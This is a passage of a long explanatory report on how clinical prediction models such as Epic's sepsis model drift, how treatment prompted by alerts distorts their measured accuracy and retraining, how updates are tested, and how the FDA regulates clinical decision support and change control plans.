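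| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had fewer of their healthier patients. That would raise the share of patients with an alert, but it can't explain why the number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The patients now in hospital must have been setting off more alerts. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

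The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so these counts don't show how many of the extra alerts were wrong. Many of the patients were very ill. But hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections, and those responses may not suit viral ones. Even a correct alert could therefore interrupt a nurse without leading to useful treatment.

### How treatment changes the record

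Predictions in intensive care are hard to check because hospitals install the models so that staff will act on them, and if the action works, the outcome changes. Balcarcel and colleagues compare this to forecasting the price of oil. A forecast that oil will become more expensive can affect the price, because people may rush to buy, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather.

One example is a model that predicts which ward patients with sepsis will develop low blood pressure within six hours. The model predicts a high risk for one patient. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure never falls. The hospital's records now show a high predicted risk and no low blood pressure, just as they would if the model had been wrong.

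Prompt treatment can make a model's correct alerts look like false alarms. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, 300 of whom would deteriorate without prompt treatment. Staff treat all 1,000 promptly and prevent 150 of the deteriorations. The hospital then records 150 deteriorations among the 1,000 flagged patients, so only 15% of the alerts appear correct, although 30% were.

If the maker retrains the model on this log, the new version learns to rate such patients at a 15% risk instead of 30%. If the hospital's alert threshold is 20% and staff treat these patients promptly only after an alert, the patients will no longer get prompt treatment.

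| | Original model in use | After retraining on the log |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk for these patients | 30% | 15% |
| Alert and prompt treatment | Yes | No |
| Deteriorations per 1,000 patients | 150 | 300 |

The retrained model fits its data well, but the number of patients who deteriorate doubles to 300. If the maker retrains it again on those cases, the alerts return and the cycle can repeat. In practice, clinicians would notice some of these patients without an alert, so the swing would probably be smaller.

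A hospital's log can understate a sepsis model's accuracy, but it can also overstate it, because an alert can prompt the orders used to define a sepsis case.

In a 2026 preprint, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon simulated how successful treatment affects the measured accuracy of a published model. They kept the model fixed and altered the patient records so that some flagged patients received an extra treatment and some of those avoided a bad outcome. The AUROC fell as treatment became more common and more effective, although the model was as good as before. In a further simulation, in which alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured positive predictive value was about 65% below its true value and the measured sensitivity about 40% below.

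### Retraining on altered outcomes

Retraining is the usual response to drift. In 2023, Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated what happens when a hospital retrains a model on data from patients whose care a model has already influenced. They used 130,000 critical-care admissions from New York and Boston, according to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*.

*AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (ACP Internist, 2023) reports that a model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a simulated hospital used it and then retrained it once. HealthDay reports that the researchers held sensitivity at 90%. The retrained model therefore caught the same share of deaths as before but raised more false alarms.

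Using one model can also make the data less reliable for another. In a separate simulation, the hospital used one model to predict acute kidney injury and later built another to predict death. Kidney injury can lead to death, so staff who prevented the injury also prevented some deaths, and the records no longer showed how dangerous the early signs had been. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When the hospital ran both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

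These losses are simulated, and their size depends on the researchers' assumptions about how often clinicians would act and how well the treatment would work. Retraining can also help. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* covers six years of predictions about which emergency patients would need a hospital bed. The average AUROC was 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.875 without it. One likely reason retraining helped here is that a bed forecast has little effect on who needs admission, so the recorded outcomes remain a fair guide for updating the model. A warning that leads to treatment can change the recorded outcome, which makes it a less reliable guide.

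### Predictions that make themselves come true

A poor prognosis can lead staff to withhold treatment, and the patient may then die because of the prediction. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that doesn't offer ECMO to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on patients from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025 the hospital therefore refuses ECMO to such patients, and they die. A model retrained on these deaths predicts a survival chance of 0%. ECMO might by then have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital has no way to find out, because none of them receives it.

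Accuracy checks can miss this kind of harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. A medical centre wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, so it reserves the treatment for the patients a model predicts will live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who would benefit most.

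In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When all of them receive radiotherapy, 70 of the first group and 50 of the second survive for six months, and the model's AUROC is 0.60. Under the new policy, only 30 of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive that long. Twenty more people have died, but the AUROC has risen to 0.70 because survival now differs more between the groups, which makes it easier for the model to separate survivors from non-survivors.

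Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a treatment helps everyone and a hospital starts giving it only to patients with a good predicted outcome, the model's AUROC will stay the same or rise. This new policy is harmful if the hospital previously treated everyone and beneficial if it previously treated no one. A harmful model can therefore keep a good AUROC, though the proof doesn't show how often this happens. The proof also assumes a single yes-or-no patient characteristic and an earlier policy of treating either everyone or no one, which is much simpler than most decisions in intensive care.

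They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after clinicians start acting on it, it has made no difference to patients. In the earlier example of 1,000 flagged patients, the model predicted a 30% risk and treatment reduced the actual rate to 15%, so the model was no longer calibrated. If the rate had stayed at 30%, the model would still have been calibrated, but the treatment would have achieved nothing.

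A fall in measured accuracy may therefore reflect successful treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest this may explain the poor result of Epic's model at Michigan in 2021, though late scores could also explain it, even if no patients benefited. Successful treatment could also have caused some of the decline that Kopanitsa measured, but that decline was associated with missing data, which suggests a problem with the inputs.

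### Estimating what would have happened

To judge or retrain a model fairly, a hospital needs to know what would have happened to the flagged patients without the alert. It cannot observe this directly for patients whom staff treated.

A hospital can start by recording which patients received treatment because of an alert. Vaid and his colleagues recommend this, and ACP Internist notes that most other proposed corrections depend on it. The nurses who use COMPOSER already choose a response to each alert, which provides part of the record. These responses don't show whether a doctor would have treated the patient anyway, and asking the doctor each time would take time that intensive-care staff don't have. Ansari and colleagues warn against simply adding treatment to the model's inputs. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so the model may learn to associate treatment with danger and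 assign a higher risk to patients whom the treatment has just protected.

A hospital could instead withhold alerts from a random subset of patients. If it withheld them for 100 of the 1,000 flagged patients in the invented example, about 30 of the 100 would deteriorate, which would reveal the true rate of 30%, give or take about nine percentage points. About 15 of those 30 would have stayed well if staff had received the alert. Ansari and colleagues object that once clinicians have come to rely on a tool, withholding its output may put patients at risk. This objection is serious if the alerts work, but much weaker for a model that nobody has shown to help patients, since those in the subset may lose nothing.

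Balcarcel et al. and van Amsterdam et al. also recommend cluster-randomised trials, which give the model to some units or groups of clinicians and not to others. Because these trials measure whether patients do better, a misleading AUROC or a contaminated log can't distort the result. They are expensive and can take years. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* warns that the model may be out of date by the time the trial ends, and that the definition of the condition can also change, as it did for sepsis in 2016.

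Causal models try to calculate the missing outcomes. A "prediction under intervention" model estimates a patient's risk under different treatment plans, for example with and without early fluids. An ordinary model gives a single risk that assumes care will continue as in the past. Balcarcel and colleagues say causal models ideally need data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, researchers have to assume that they have measured every important reason why some patients received the treatment and others didn't. This assumption is hard to meet in intensive care, because a doctor may act on a patient's appearance, which no database contains.

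Ansari and colleagues use causal methods to correct the accuracy figures without changing the model. They estimate how much extra treatment the alerts caused and how much that treatment lowers risk, then add the prevented outcomes back. In the invented example, the alerts led to prompt treatment for 1,000 patients, which lowered their risk by 15 percentage points and so prevented 150 deteriorations. Adding these to the 150 in the hospital's log gives the true figure of 300. The correction is accurate only if the estimate of the treatment's effect is accurate. If the hospital estimated the reduction at only 5 points, it would calculate that 20% of alerts were correct instead of 30%.

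The correction worked well in simulations, where the researchers knew the true answer. It assumes the model influences clinicians only through its alerts, so it could fail in a hospital where doctors also look at scores below the alert threshold. It also allows only one prediction per patient or hospital stay. Most sepsis models rescore each patient throughout the stay, so the correction can't be used with them in their current form.

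## Updating a model and testing the update

A hospital whose model has become less accurate can move the alert threshold, correct the risk scale, tune the model to local patients or install a retrained version. Larger updates can fix more problems, but they also make earlier test results a less reliable guide to how the model will behave.

### From a new threshold to a new model

Moving the threshold trades missed cases against false alarms without changing the model or its scores. The AUROC stays the same because the patients' ranking doesn't change. A hospital can test a new threshold on stored scores and easily reverse the change. But if a septic patient's score is similar to everyone else's, any threshold low enough to catch that patient also flags most of the ward.

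Recalibration changes the scores but not their order. The usual method works on the odds, which are the risk divided by one minus the risk. It takes the logarithm of the odds for each patient and applies the same correction to all of them:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The hospital chooses a and b so that the corrected risks match recent outcomes. Changing a shifts all the risks up or down, and changing b spreads them out or pulls them together. As long as b is positive, the ranking of patients and the AUROC do not change.

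Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of sepsis for a group of patients, but only 10% develop it. With b left at 1, the correction multiplies everyone's odds by 0.44, so a predicted risk of 20% becomes 10%, and 50% becomes 31%. If the hospital leaves its alert threshold at 20%, the model will now flag only patients whose old score was at least 36%. This unintentionally makes the alert less sensitive, so a hospital that recalibrates also needs to reset the threshold.

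*Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) gives a simulated example of the problem that recalibration is meant to solve. As the condition's frequency gradually changes over 12 months, the AUROC stays near 0.83, but the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual risk, rises from 0.02 to 0.12. The model still ranks patients as well as before, so it may not need retraining. However, recalibration depends on trustworthy outcome data. If treatment prompted by alerts has prevented some outcomes, the corrected risk estimates will be too low.

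Local tuning changes the model's parameters, so it can also change how the model ranks patients by risk. It can help where a hospital's patients or practices differ from those in the original training data, but the hospital may have too few cases. If 3% of encounters involve sepsis, 5,000 past encounters contain only about 150 cases, and the model may fit chance patterns in them. Tuning can also fit the model to local practices that later change.

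Full retraining can replace everything, including the inputs, the type of model and the definition of sepsis. It is the only one of these updates that can remove a bad input or correct a bad label. It can also change which patients the model misses. Two versions may each catch 60 of 100 septic patients but miss a different 40, so a similar overall score doesn't mean the new version performs the same as the old one for each kind of patient.

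Some experimental models change more often than models updated in these ways. *Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (2025) describes an intensive care model that adjusts itself to each input in five small steps, makes its prediction and then returns to its original parameters. The reset stops errors from building up across patients. But the parameters used for each prediction exist only briefly, so there is no numbered version to test, and an evaluator would have to test the whole adjustment procedure.

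### Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model

The second version of Epic's model, released in 2022, combined full retraining with local tuning. It replaced version 1's regression formula with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each built to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1.

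Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, using live scores from the months after each system switched to it. All four had tuned the model on their own past patients. After exclusions, 7,401 encounters involved sepsis. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold at the score that caught 60% of septic patients.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
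|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The AUROC was higher at Emory and MetroHealth, which include community or safety-net hospitals, than at the two specialist referral centres. Most sepsis at Emory and MetroHealth began in the emergency department, whereas most at the referral centres began later in the stay. Wong and colleagues think the model probably detects sepsis that is present on arrival better than sepsis that develops in hospital. This matters for intensive care because patients there often develop sepsis after days of treatment, but the study did not report intensive-care results separately.

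MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

A hospital can't simply copy another's settings, because the same threshold can catch different shares of septic patients at different hospitals. Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25 would have caught fewer than 60% of septic patients at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three systems, where it would also have produced more false alarms than the table indicates.

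### Patients the test left out

Because early scores vary too much, Epic advises hospitals to disregard those from the first hour unless the result of a complete blood count, a routine blood test, is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour without that result. This removed 9.8% of septic encounters at Emory, 15.4% at Oregon, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% at Michigan.

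The exclusion makes sense for testing the model's usable scores, but a hospital also needs to know what share of all its septic patients the model will catch in time. If the excluded patients count as missed, sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. These lower figures may overstate the harm, since patients who are septic within an hour of arrival are often visibly ill and staff may not need an alert. Faster blood tests could also reduce the number of patients without a usable score.

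### The alert burden

The number of alerts staff must check to find one case of sepsis depends on how long they are prepared to wait for it to appear. Wong and colleagues calculated this number for three waiting periods.

| Sepsis begins within | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| The rest of the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

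In the four-hour figures, a score that crosses the threshold ten hours before sepsis begins counts as a false alarm, although ten hours' notice could be valuable. The whole-stay figures have the opposite problem, because they count a warning as correct even if it came days before the infection. Wong and colleagues suggest that the longer period suits decisions such as adding a patient to a watch list. The four-hour figures are more relevant to a nurse deciding whether to call a doctor now.

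In these numbers, each 15-minute score above the threshold also counts as a separate alert, so a patient whose score stays above it for a whole day generates 96 alerts. If each alert silenced further ones for eight hours, staff would receive three.

Wong and colleagues simulated silencing repeat alerts about the same patient for eight hours at all four systems. This substantially reduced the number of alerts, but the positive predictive value stayed low, because silencing doesn't improve the model's ability to distinguish septic patients from others. It could also hide a deterioration that begins during the silent period.

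Most alerts came soon after admission. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives counts for version 2 with a threshold of 25 and an eight-hour silent period after each alert. Two hours into the stay, the model flagged 3,601 of 26,498 patients, and 200 of those alerts, about one in 18, were correct. At 12 hours, it flagged 83 of the 10,063 patients still being followed. Four of those alerts were correct, and 37 septic patients had no alert. Some of the 37 may have set off an earlier alert and still been in the silent period.

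### How much of the improvement came from tuning

After the switch, the four systems kept version 1 running in the background without showing its scores to clinicians. Wong and colleagues could therefore compare both versions on the same patients, using the same definition of sepsis.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

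Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. Its performance also fell less when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Its AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the septic patients it flagged, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order, depending on the site.

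The comparison may favour version 2 slightly. The first-hour rule applied only to version 2, but the researchers excluded the same patients from both tests, and version 1 may have given useful scores to some of them. Clinicians also saw only version 2's alerts, which could have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that define a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which suggests this effect was small. Neither problem seems large enough to explain version 2's consistent advantage at four health systems.

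It is much harder to say why version 2 was better, because Epic had changed the type of model, the inputs and the sepsis definition used in training, and each health system had then tuned the model. Any of these changes could have raised the AUROC. For example, removing antibiotic orders from the inputs could explain, even without tuning, why version 2 kept its accuracy before treatment.

Comparing the sites can't isolate the effect of tuning either, because all four systems had tuned the model and their patients differed. To do that, researchers would need to run two copies of version 2 on the same patients, one tuned and one as Epic supplied it. Without that comparison, a small hospital that can't tune the model well should not assume it will get the same results.

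### When the model and the test data both change

Testing the old and new versions on the same patients is the clearest way to judge an update. However, developers often collect new test data for each version, because repeated use of one test set can lead them to build a model that suits that set. If the score then rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the model may have improved, or the new patients may have been easier to classify.

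Burgon and colleagues, the FDA researchers, propose three measures to separate these effects. They need the scores of both versions on both datasets. In this invented case, the score is the AUROC:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| New model | 0.74 | 0.78 |

A maker that tested each version only on its own data would report a fall from 0.80 to 0.78 and might reject the update. That would probably be a mistake, given the other two scores.

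Learning is the improvement due to the model, measured on the new data:

learning = new model on new data − old model on new data = 0.78 − 0.70 = 0.08

Potential is how much harder the new data are for the old model. It is the loss the hospital would have seen if nobody had updated anything:

potential = old model on old data − old model on new data = 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10

The change in the reported score is learning minus potential, or 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.02. The new data were harder, which lowered the score by 0.10, and the update recovered 0.08 of that.

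Retention is how well the new model does on earlier data. With only one earlier dataset, it is the new model's score on that dataset, which here is 0.74. With several, it is a weighted average:

retention = sum of (weight × new model's score) over all earlier datasets

Burgon and colleagues give older datasets less weight when calculating retention. They multiply the weight by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, for each step back in time, then scale the weights to add up to 1. With two earlier datasets, the more recent gets a weight of 0.62 and the older 0.38. If the new model scored 0.80 on the more recent dataset and 0.60 on the older one, retention would be 0.72, compared with a plain average of 0.70.

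Retention is a single score, so measuring a change requires comparing it with the old model's score on the same data. In the invented case, the old model scored 0.80 on the old data and the new one scores 0.74, a loss of 0.06. That loss may be harmless if the hospital has since closed the unit that treated those patients, but it may cause problems if they had a winter virus that will return.

The measures can be used with any score, but the choice of score affects the result. In Chakraborty's simulation the AUROC hardly changed, so potential measured by AUROC would be close to zero, and a hospital might conclude that nothing had changed, even though the deterioration would be obvious from the calibration error. If earlier alerts have altered the outcomes in the new data, this affects every score computed on that data, and the measures can't correct for it.

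### Three simulations with chest X-rays

Burgon and colleagues tried the measures on a model that classifies chest X-rays as showing disease or not. They simulated changes in the patient population by mixing real images from two collections and two types of X-ray equipment in different proportions. Each simulation had a first version of the model and four updates. For every version they used 1,050 patients for training, 150 for tuning and 300 for testing, half of them with the disease, and they repeated each simulation 25 times.

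In one simulation, the population shifted gradually from one group to another. Potential was highest at the first update, when the new group appeared, and learning closely followed potential. The AUROC and retention stayed fairly stable. The model adapted to the new patients without losing much accuracy on the earlier ones.

The researchers then repeated the gradual shift but froze all of the model except its last layer, a common way to limit how far an update can change a model. Freezing preserved what the model had already learned, and retention again stayed stable, but freezing also limited the model's ability to adapt. Learning never reached potential, and the AUROC fell with successive updates.

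In the last simulation the population moved through three groups, so the changes came faster. The AUROC was highest at the second update, but potential was lowest, which suggests that the model did well mainly because the test patients were easier. When another new group arrived at the third update, the AUROC dipped, but learning and retention rose, so the update had still helped.

These simulations show that the measures can detect problems the researchers built in, but not how often such problems occur in hospitals. The researchers also kept disease prevalence at 50% in every dataset, so the simulations didn't test changes in prevalence, one of the main ways real patient populations change.

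### What retraining loses on intensive-care data

Intensive-care records show more realistically what a model can lose when it is updated. In *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability*, King, Krueger and colleagues (2026) trained models on MIMIC-III, a set of records from a Boston hospital, then retrained them on intensive-care patients from one of four US regions. The regions differed in their record-keeping as well as their patients. Staff in the Northeast recorded a patient's level of consciousness about once every two hours on average, compared with about every nine or ten hours in the West, and the Midwest data contained no record of one common circulation test.

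The team tested each retrained model on patients from Boston and on patients from the new region, then averaged the two AUROCs. One task was to identify which of 25 acute conditions a patient had, including pneumonia and septicaemia. Before retraining, the model had an AUROC of 0.76 on Boston patients.

| Region | Plain retraining | Protected parameters | Replay of old cases | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
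| South | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Midwest | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| West | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Northeast | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Plain retraining uses only the new patients, so the model can lose what it learned from the old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Protecting parameters means penalizing changes during training to the parameters that mattered most for the old patients. Replay mixes some old cases, here 500, into the new training data. Replay accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the penalty alone barely helped on this task.

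The effect depended on the task. For predicting death in hospital, plain retraining gave an average AUROC of about 0.85, and using both methods raised it by only 0.01 to 0.02. King and colleagues attribute this partly to the similarity between Boston and the regions on this task. For hourly predictions of whether a patient would die within 24 hours, no method was best in every region, and plain retraining beat replay in the Northeast.

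The average also combines accuracy on new patients with accuracy on old ones, so it doesn't show where the loss occurred. Burgon's team would measure the two separately, as learning and retention. A hospital that tunes a model only for its own patients may not care how well it still works in Boston, but a maker that sends one version to every hospital should care a great deal. Replay also requires passing patient records from one hospital to the next, which privacy rules may prevent.

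### An update that traded one error for another

Sometimes an update has to handle new inputs as well as new patients. In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated a hospital that stops recording the measurements behind SIRS, an older definition of sepsis, and starts recording those needed for SOFA. They used MIMIC data and a model made of readable rules, which a large language model writes and revises as computer code. They built the first rules from 1,000 patients, but after the switch the system had only 40 new patients from which to revise them.

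The researchers compared the revised rules with rules built from scratch on the same 40 patients.

| | Built from scratch | Revised from the old rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 81.2% | 89.1% |
| Specificity | 37.0% | 28.7% |
| Accuracy | 59.1% | 58.9% |

Starting from the old rules raised sensitivity by about eight percentage points, lowered specificity by about the same amount, and barely changed overall accuracy. Xu and colleagues emphasise a gain in the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, but they acknowledge that the rules had become more likely to flag patients and had not improved on every measure.

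The trade-off looks even in this test because about half the test patients had the condition, as the accuracy figures imply. In a hospital where 4% of patients have it, the same percentages would mean 32 more cases caught per 10,000 patients and about 800 more false alarms. The revised rules would flag about 7,200 of the 10,000 patients. A hospital could get a similar trade-off from many models by lowering the threshold for flagging a patient, without retraining.

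The experiment doesn't show whether the updated model was better or worse than the old one had been before the switch, because the two stages used different test patients and different inputs, and the old rules relied on measurements missing from the new records. Burgon's measures of learning and potential would have the same problem. Both require the old model's score on new data, which a hospital can't calculate without the old inputs, so staff would need to record both sets of measurements for a period.

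### Deciding whether to accept an update

An update can improve one measure of performance and worsen another, so a hospital needs to decide beforehand which changes it will accept. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to do this for AI systems that write clinical text. It cites a change to a system's instructions that cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points, as judged by another AI model, but reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model tested.

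The team should compare the new version directly with the one it would replace, using a sealed set of cases not used in development. They should set the acceptance criteria in advance and check separately for harm to particular groups of patients. For a small change that is easy to reverse, a test on stored cases followed by a monitored launch may be enough. A broad, high-risk change that would be hard to reverse needs a test in live use.

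Most of this advice also suits a sepsis model. Before an update, a hospital could require the new version to catch at least as many septic patients as the old one without exceeding a set number of alerts per nurse. The sealed cases are harder to maintain, because once developers use the results to revise the model, the set is no longer independent. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that rotating the cases doesn't solve this by itself. A hospital with a few hundred sepsis cases a year may not have enough to seal a fresh set for every version.

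They also recommend deciding in advance what would make the hospital go back to the old version. That is practical only if the old version still works. The four health systems in the Epic study kept version 1 running in the background, so they could keep comparing the two versions on current patients and could have gone back to version 1 if version 2 had failed.

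## How regulators approve models that change

Regulators review updates to a sepsis model only if the law treats the model as a medical device. US law exempts some clinical decision support software, and Epic's sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorisation. Makers of software that counts as a device can now agree some changes with the FDA in advance. The rules on such changes are less settled in Europe and Britain.

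### What counts as a device in the United States

Congress created the exemption in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of the Act's criteria. FDA's current guidance on the criteria is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

| Criterion | Exempt software | How a tool can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs | Does not analyse images, raw signals from laboratory instruments, or signals and patterns from monitors | It analyses the pressure wave in an artery, as the Hypotension Prediction Index does |
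| 2. Information | Displays or analyses medical information, such as test results, symptoms and guidelines | It uses data with no accepted relevance to the decision, such as some genetic variants |
| 3. Output | Gives a health professional options or recommendations to consider | It gives a specific diagnosis or directs treatment |
| 4. Review | Lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't mainly rely on it | It supports an urgent decision, which leaves no time to check |

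Medical information can be hard to distinguish from a pattern. The FDA treats one blood glucose result as medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters generally don't form a pattern by themselves, but hourly heart rate and oxygen readings do if software analyses them for signs of deterioration. Yet software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several possible intravenous fluids can be exempt.

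Many sepsis models take in vital signs every hour or more often, so they may well fail the first criterion. Even with acceptable inputs, they would fail other criteria. The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a professional. The agency says this software fails criteria 3 and 4 because its alert is a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision.

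The objection to time-critical software is based on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The FDA argues that this tendency grows when people must act urgently, because they can't properly consider other information. A sepsis alert falls under regulation because it prompts fast action, which is also the main reason it is useful.

Better documentation can't solve that problem, but it can determine whether less urgent software counts as a device. To meet criterion 4, the FDA recommends that makers describe the inputs, the method, the data behind it and the validation results in plain language, and that the software flag missing data for each patient. One of the agency's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, and doctors have plenty of time to consider its advice.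 It's still a device, because the maker doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, whether the test data were independent, or which variables most influenced each recommendation.

Some intensive-care tools could still qualify as non-device software. At an industry town hall in March 2026, transcribed in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA staff said that software isn't automatically a device because it issues alerts or is used for intensive-care patients. They also said that a prediction of harm within 24 hours doesn't always fail criterion 4, which depends on whether the clinician has time to review the basis for the recommendation. A list of patients at raised risk that doctors discuss on the morning round might therefore meet the criterion, even though an alarm would not.

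Staff also said that large language models can meet criterion 4 if the clinician can independently review the basis for their recommendations. Few makers of such tools have sought or gained device approval for them. As of May 2025, Freyer and colleagues counted two approved devices built on large language models, one in the EU and one in the UK, and none in the United States. They also say that Glass Health, a commercial tool for health professionals, would count as a device at least in the EU but lacks the necessary approval.

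### What the January 2026 revision changed

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated a risk score for a specific disease as a diagnostic output, so any software that produced one failed criterion 3. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that opponents of the guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the agency had imposed conditions the law didn't contain and was holding back new products.

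The FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 and dropped the statement about risk scores. It also said it would not enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency reissued the text on 29 January to remove leftover references to time-critical decisions from its discussion of criterion 3, so urgency now counts only under criterion 4.

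The agency's paired examples show where the new policy stops.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still regulates |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care |
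| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Does the same but also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose bacterial infection |

Software in the left-hand column is still legally a device, but the FDA has chosen not to regulate it. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note that the agency could reverse that decision. They also find the time limit unclear. The FDA requires review for a 24-hour prediction but not for a prediction of "future" events, and it hasn't said where the line between them falls.

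Gonzalez and Newberger welcome some of the changes but question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They call it unusual that the agency didn't ask for public comment on a revision of this size, and they warn that risk scores that haven't been properly validated can harm patients. The next day the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) calls the January changes a significant shift in how the FDA regulates digital health.

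The revision changes much less for intensive care. Sepsis alarms, deterioration alerts and predictions from monitor signals all remain on the FDA's list of devices. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that moving the urgency test from one criterion to another makes no practical difference, since software has to meet all four. The revision matters more for less urgent tools, such as a score that estimates a patient's risk of death a year after leaving intensive care.

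### Sepsis models inside record systems

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model was already in wide use when the FDA issued its final interpretation of the exemption in 2022, six years after Congress set the criteria. Epic supplied the model with its record system, and hospitals decided whether to turn it on.

Under current FDA guidance, software that analyses a patient's record and alerts staff to sepsis is a device. Epic's model closely fits that description. However, the guidance is not legally binding, and makers can propose other approaches that satisfy the law. It also does not name any product or set a date by which existing products must apply. A maker could argue that its score only informs a nurse's judgement, but it would still have to explain how the nurse has time to review the basis for an urgent warning.

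Hospitals can choose between sepsis tools whose evidence the FDA has reviewed, such as Sepsis ImmunoScore, and tools whose evidence it hasn't. FDA review also affects updates. If Epic's sepsis model had been an authorised device, the company would normally have needed the FDA's agreement to replace version 1 with version 2. Instead, Epic and its customers tested version 2 themselves, and a small hospital may lack the staff to do that.

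### The three parts of a change control plan

The maker of an authorised device must normally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative for AI devices, called a predetermined change control plan, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The maker includes the plan in the application for the device itself and describes changes it expects to make later. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

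FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts a plan should contain. FDA drafted the guidance for machine learning but broadened the title of the final version to cover all AI-enabled devices, according to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025). The August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts. The right-hand column below applies them to an invented sepsis model.

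| Part | What the maker provides | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific planned changes and the performance the changed device should reach | Retrain once a year on recent patients, with the same inputs and for the same kind of patient |
| Modification protocol | Methods for managing data, retraining, testing and releasing updates, with acceptance limits set in advance | Test at three hospitals that supplied no training data; require at least 60% sensitivity and a positive predictive value of at least 20% |
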